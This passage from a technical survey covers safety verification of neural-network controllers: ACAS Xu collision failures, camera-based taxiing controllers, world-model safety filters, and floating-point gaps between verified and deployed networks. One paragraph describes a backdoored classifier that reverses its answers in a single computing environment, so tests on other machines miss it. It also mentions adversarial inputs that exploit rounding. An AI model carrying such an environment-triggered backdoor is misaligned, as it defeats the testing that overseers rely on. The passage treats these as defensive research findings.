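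In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. The intruder was passing directly behind the aircraft when the advice switched, so its angle, which is an input to the network, jumped from −180 to 180 degrees even though its direction had hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

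Random simulation would have made the system look much safer. In 1.5 million random encounters, there were about 17 collisions on average when the aircraft were at equal altitude, and 0.07 when they approached the same altitude during the encounter. In 150 million encounters at equal altitude, no aircraft with the system on board collided at more than 452 feet per second, while the backward analysis found a collision at 882.

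The 90.3% figure applies only to one pair of speeds and a much shorter detection range, so these results do not contradict it. The results concern networks trained from an early prototype, so they do not necessarily apply to every version of ACAS Xu.

When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. That proof has two gaps. It does not cover the original networks, whose inputs are not rounded, and it checks for collisions only once a second, while the aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second. Adding the rounding step to the deployed controller closes the first gap but somewhat reduces performance. Closing the second requires enlarging the collision zone to include everything the aircraft could cross between checks.

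### Controllers that see through a camera

The collision-avoidance analyses assume that the controller knows the positions and speeds of both aircraft, but a camera-based controller receives only an image. A grid solver uses the controller's commands only at the grid nodes, so Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, could compute them by simulation, without a formula for the images. They placed a simulated taxiing aircraft at each of about a million nodes, rendered the view from its wing camera, ran the image through the vision network and the steering law, and stored the command. The Hamilton-Jacobi solver then used the stored commands as the controller.

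The tube computed with the real network was larger than the one computed for the same steering law with perfect vision, and the difference was greatest near the edges of the runway. When the aircraft was close to an edge and pointed away from the centreline, the camera image showed little of the runway, and the network's estimates of position and heading were inaccurate. The unsafe region also changed with the aircraft's position along the runway, because different features were in the camera's view.

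A single error bound for all states, like the one Lin and colleagues took from simulated images, would not show where these weak spots are. The stored commands preserve them, but each command comes from only one image, for one runway and time of day. The nodes are 0.22 metres apart across the runway and 1.5 metres along it, so a shadow or a painted mark could change the command between them. A failure that the solver finds can be replayed in the simulator, but the states outside the tube have no comparable guarantee. Both studies also depend on rendered images resembling real ones.

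ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the camera with another network that generates small greyscale images from the aircraft's state and two random numbers. A verifier can then bound the image generator and the controller together. The guarantee covers every image the generator can produce, but a real camera may produce others.

A follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), uses the failures found this way to train a monitor that switches to a fallback controller, and to retrain the vision-based controller. Both measures address known failures. An engineer would have to recompute the tube to find out whether retraining had introduced new ones.

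### Solving the equation in a learned state

Some failures, such as spilling a drink, are hard to express in positions and speeds. Since 2025, several groups have therefore solved a discrete-time form of the equation in a state that a network learns from images. They use a *world model*, which has two parts. An encoder compresses the current image, together with the previous prediction, into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. A dynamics network predicts the next z from the current one and an action. A classifier l(z), trained on labelled examples, marks failures. The value function then satisfies

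V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions a of V(next z) }

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a latent state with 544 components, far too many for a grid, so it trains V by reinforcement learning on predicted trajectories. *AnySafe* (2025) extends the approach by letting the user specify a failure with an image at run time.

These methods look for the best action and use V as a safety filter, so testing a given controller would again require replacing the maximum with that controller's own action. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) defines the states with V < 0 as those from which failure is inevitable, but when a world model supplies the dynamics, failure is inevitable only in that model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that a cup stays upright, V is too high at that state, no matter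 how accurately the equation is solved.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, measure a world model's prediction errors while the robot runs. At each step, they compare the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the new image. They use recent differences to choose a radius q, then take the lowest value of V within q of the next predicted state, so larger errors make the filter more cautious.

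Their guarantee concerns how often the error exceeds the radius. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of such steps in a run of T steps is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ)

Here α is the target share, λ sets how fast the radius adapts, and α_cal and α_traj are tolerances for calibration on earlier runs. If α, α_traj and λ are all 0.05 and the run has 200 steps, the bound is 20%, or 40 steps, all of which could come just before a collision. The theorem also doesn't show that l identifies every failure or that V is correct for the states within the radius, so it doesn't guarantee physical safety. The filter searches for the lowest V by gradient descent, which may stop at a value that is too high.

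### Rounding and the order of addition

Even if the plant and camera are modelled perfectly, the network on the vehicle may compute slightly different numbers from the network in the proof, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) constructs adversarial images against networks that a verifier had certified as robust. It recommends modelling the rounding in both the verifier and the deployed software, or using networks with low-precision integer arithmetic, which avoids floating-point error.

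*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that higher precision in the verifier does not solve this, because the deployed network still does its own floating-point arithmetic. The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of addition, which can vary with the hardware and software. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

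The paper illustrates how an attacker could exploit this with a classifier that behaves normally in most computing environments but reverses its answer for most inputs in one of them. Because the environment triggers the change without any special input, testing the network on another machine would not reveal it.

For an ordinary steering network, the slightly wider command range suggested earlier usually covers rounding differences. When a controller picks the highest-scoring command, a tiny difference can reverse a near tie and turn the aircraft the other way, so the analysis should allow every command whose score is within the rounding margin of the best. Bak and Tran's method runs the network itself, so it doesn't need to bound the rounding error, but its result applies to the deployed controller only if the deployed software and hardware give the same outputs.

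### When the disturbance leaves the data

Engineers often estimate the plant's disturbance bound from recorded motion, as Gupta and Hwang did for their learned models, but the solver applies that bound at every grid state, including those the recordings never reached. States close to failure are probably rare in the data because people operating a robot try to avoid them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example whose training data contain no run that enters the failure set.

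A bound that is too small makes the tube too small, as the faulty speed limit did for the earlier cart. A bound based on recordings made on dry ground would be too small for a wet surface where the cart rolls faster.

One remedy is to count it as a failure when the plant leaves the region where the recordings support the bound. The engineer replaces l with the smaller of l and the distance to the region's border. A positive V then means that the plant avoids the obstacle and stays inside that region. This works if the bound varies only with the state, but a wet patch can invalidate the bound even at a position that the recordings cover well.

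Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. One existing filter measures unfamiliarity by the disagreement among several prediction networks. That disagreement stayed low throughout the zone even though the predictions were wrong, and the car collided. With a filter based on observed prediction errors, the car turned away in time.

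This result is good evidence for measuring prediction errors directly, but the theorem doesn't cover it if the calibration runs contain no slippery zone, because the theorem requires the new run to be statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs. The calibration runs also set an upper limit on the radius. If the errors on the slippery surface exceed that limit, the filter cannot enlarge the radius enough to cover them.

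Another remedy is to compute the largest disturbance for which the verdict still holds. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for the Mountain Car task. Their controller pushes with a force of up to 1, and they proved that the car always reaches the goal for disturbances of up to 0.25. In simulations where the disturbance always opposed the controller, the car still reached the goal for disturbances of up to 0.5, so part of the gap between the two limits may come from conservatism in the proof. Random disturbances made no visible difference at any level, so tests using only those would not have revealed a limit. For the collision-avoidance system, the proof held when pilots could accelerate at up to a third of gravity but failed when they could reach half. An operator can compare such limits with measured accelerations, much as *ConDR*'s margin can be compared with the expected model error.

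A monitor on the vehicle can compare measured motion with the assumed bound. If the assumed limit is 0.6 metres per second and the cart moves 9 centimetres in a tenth of a second, the guarantee no longer applies. By then the cart may be too close to the drop to stop, so the fallback controller needs a safe set computed for the larger disturbance, and the monitor has to act before the cart leaves that set.
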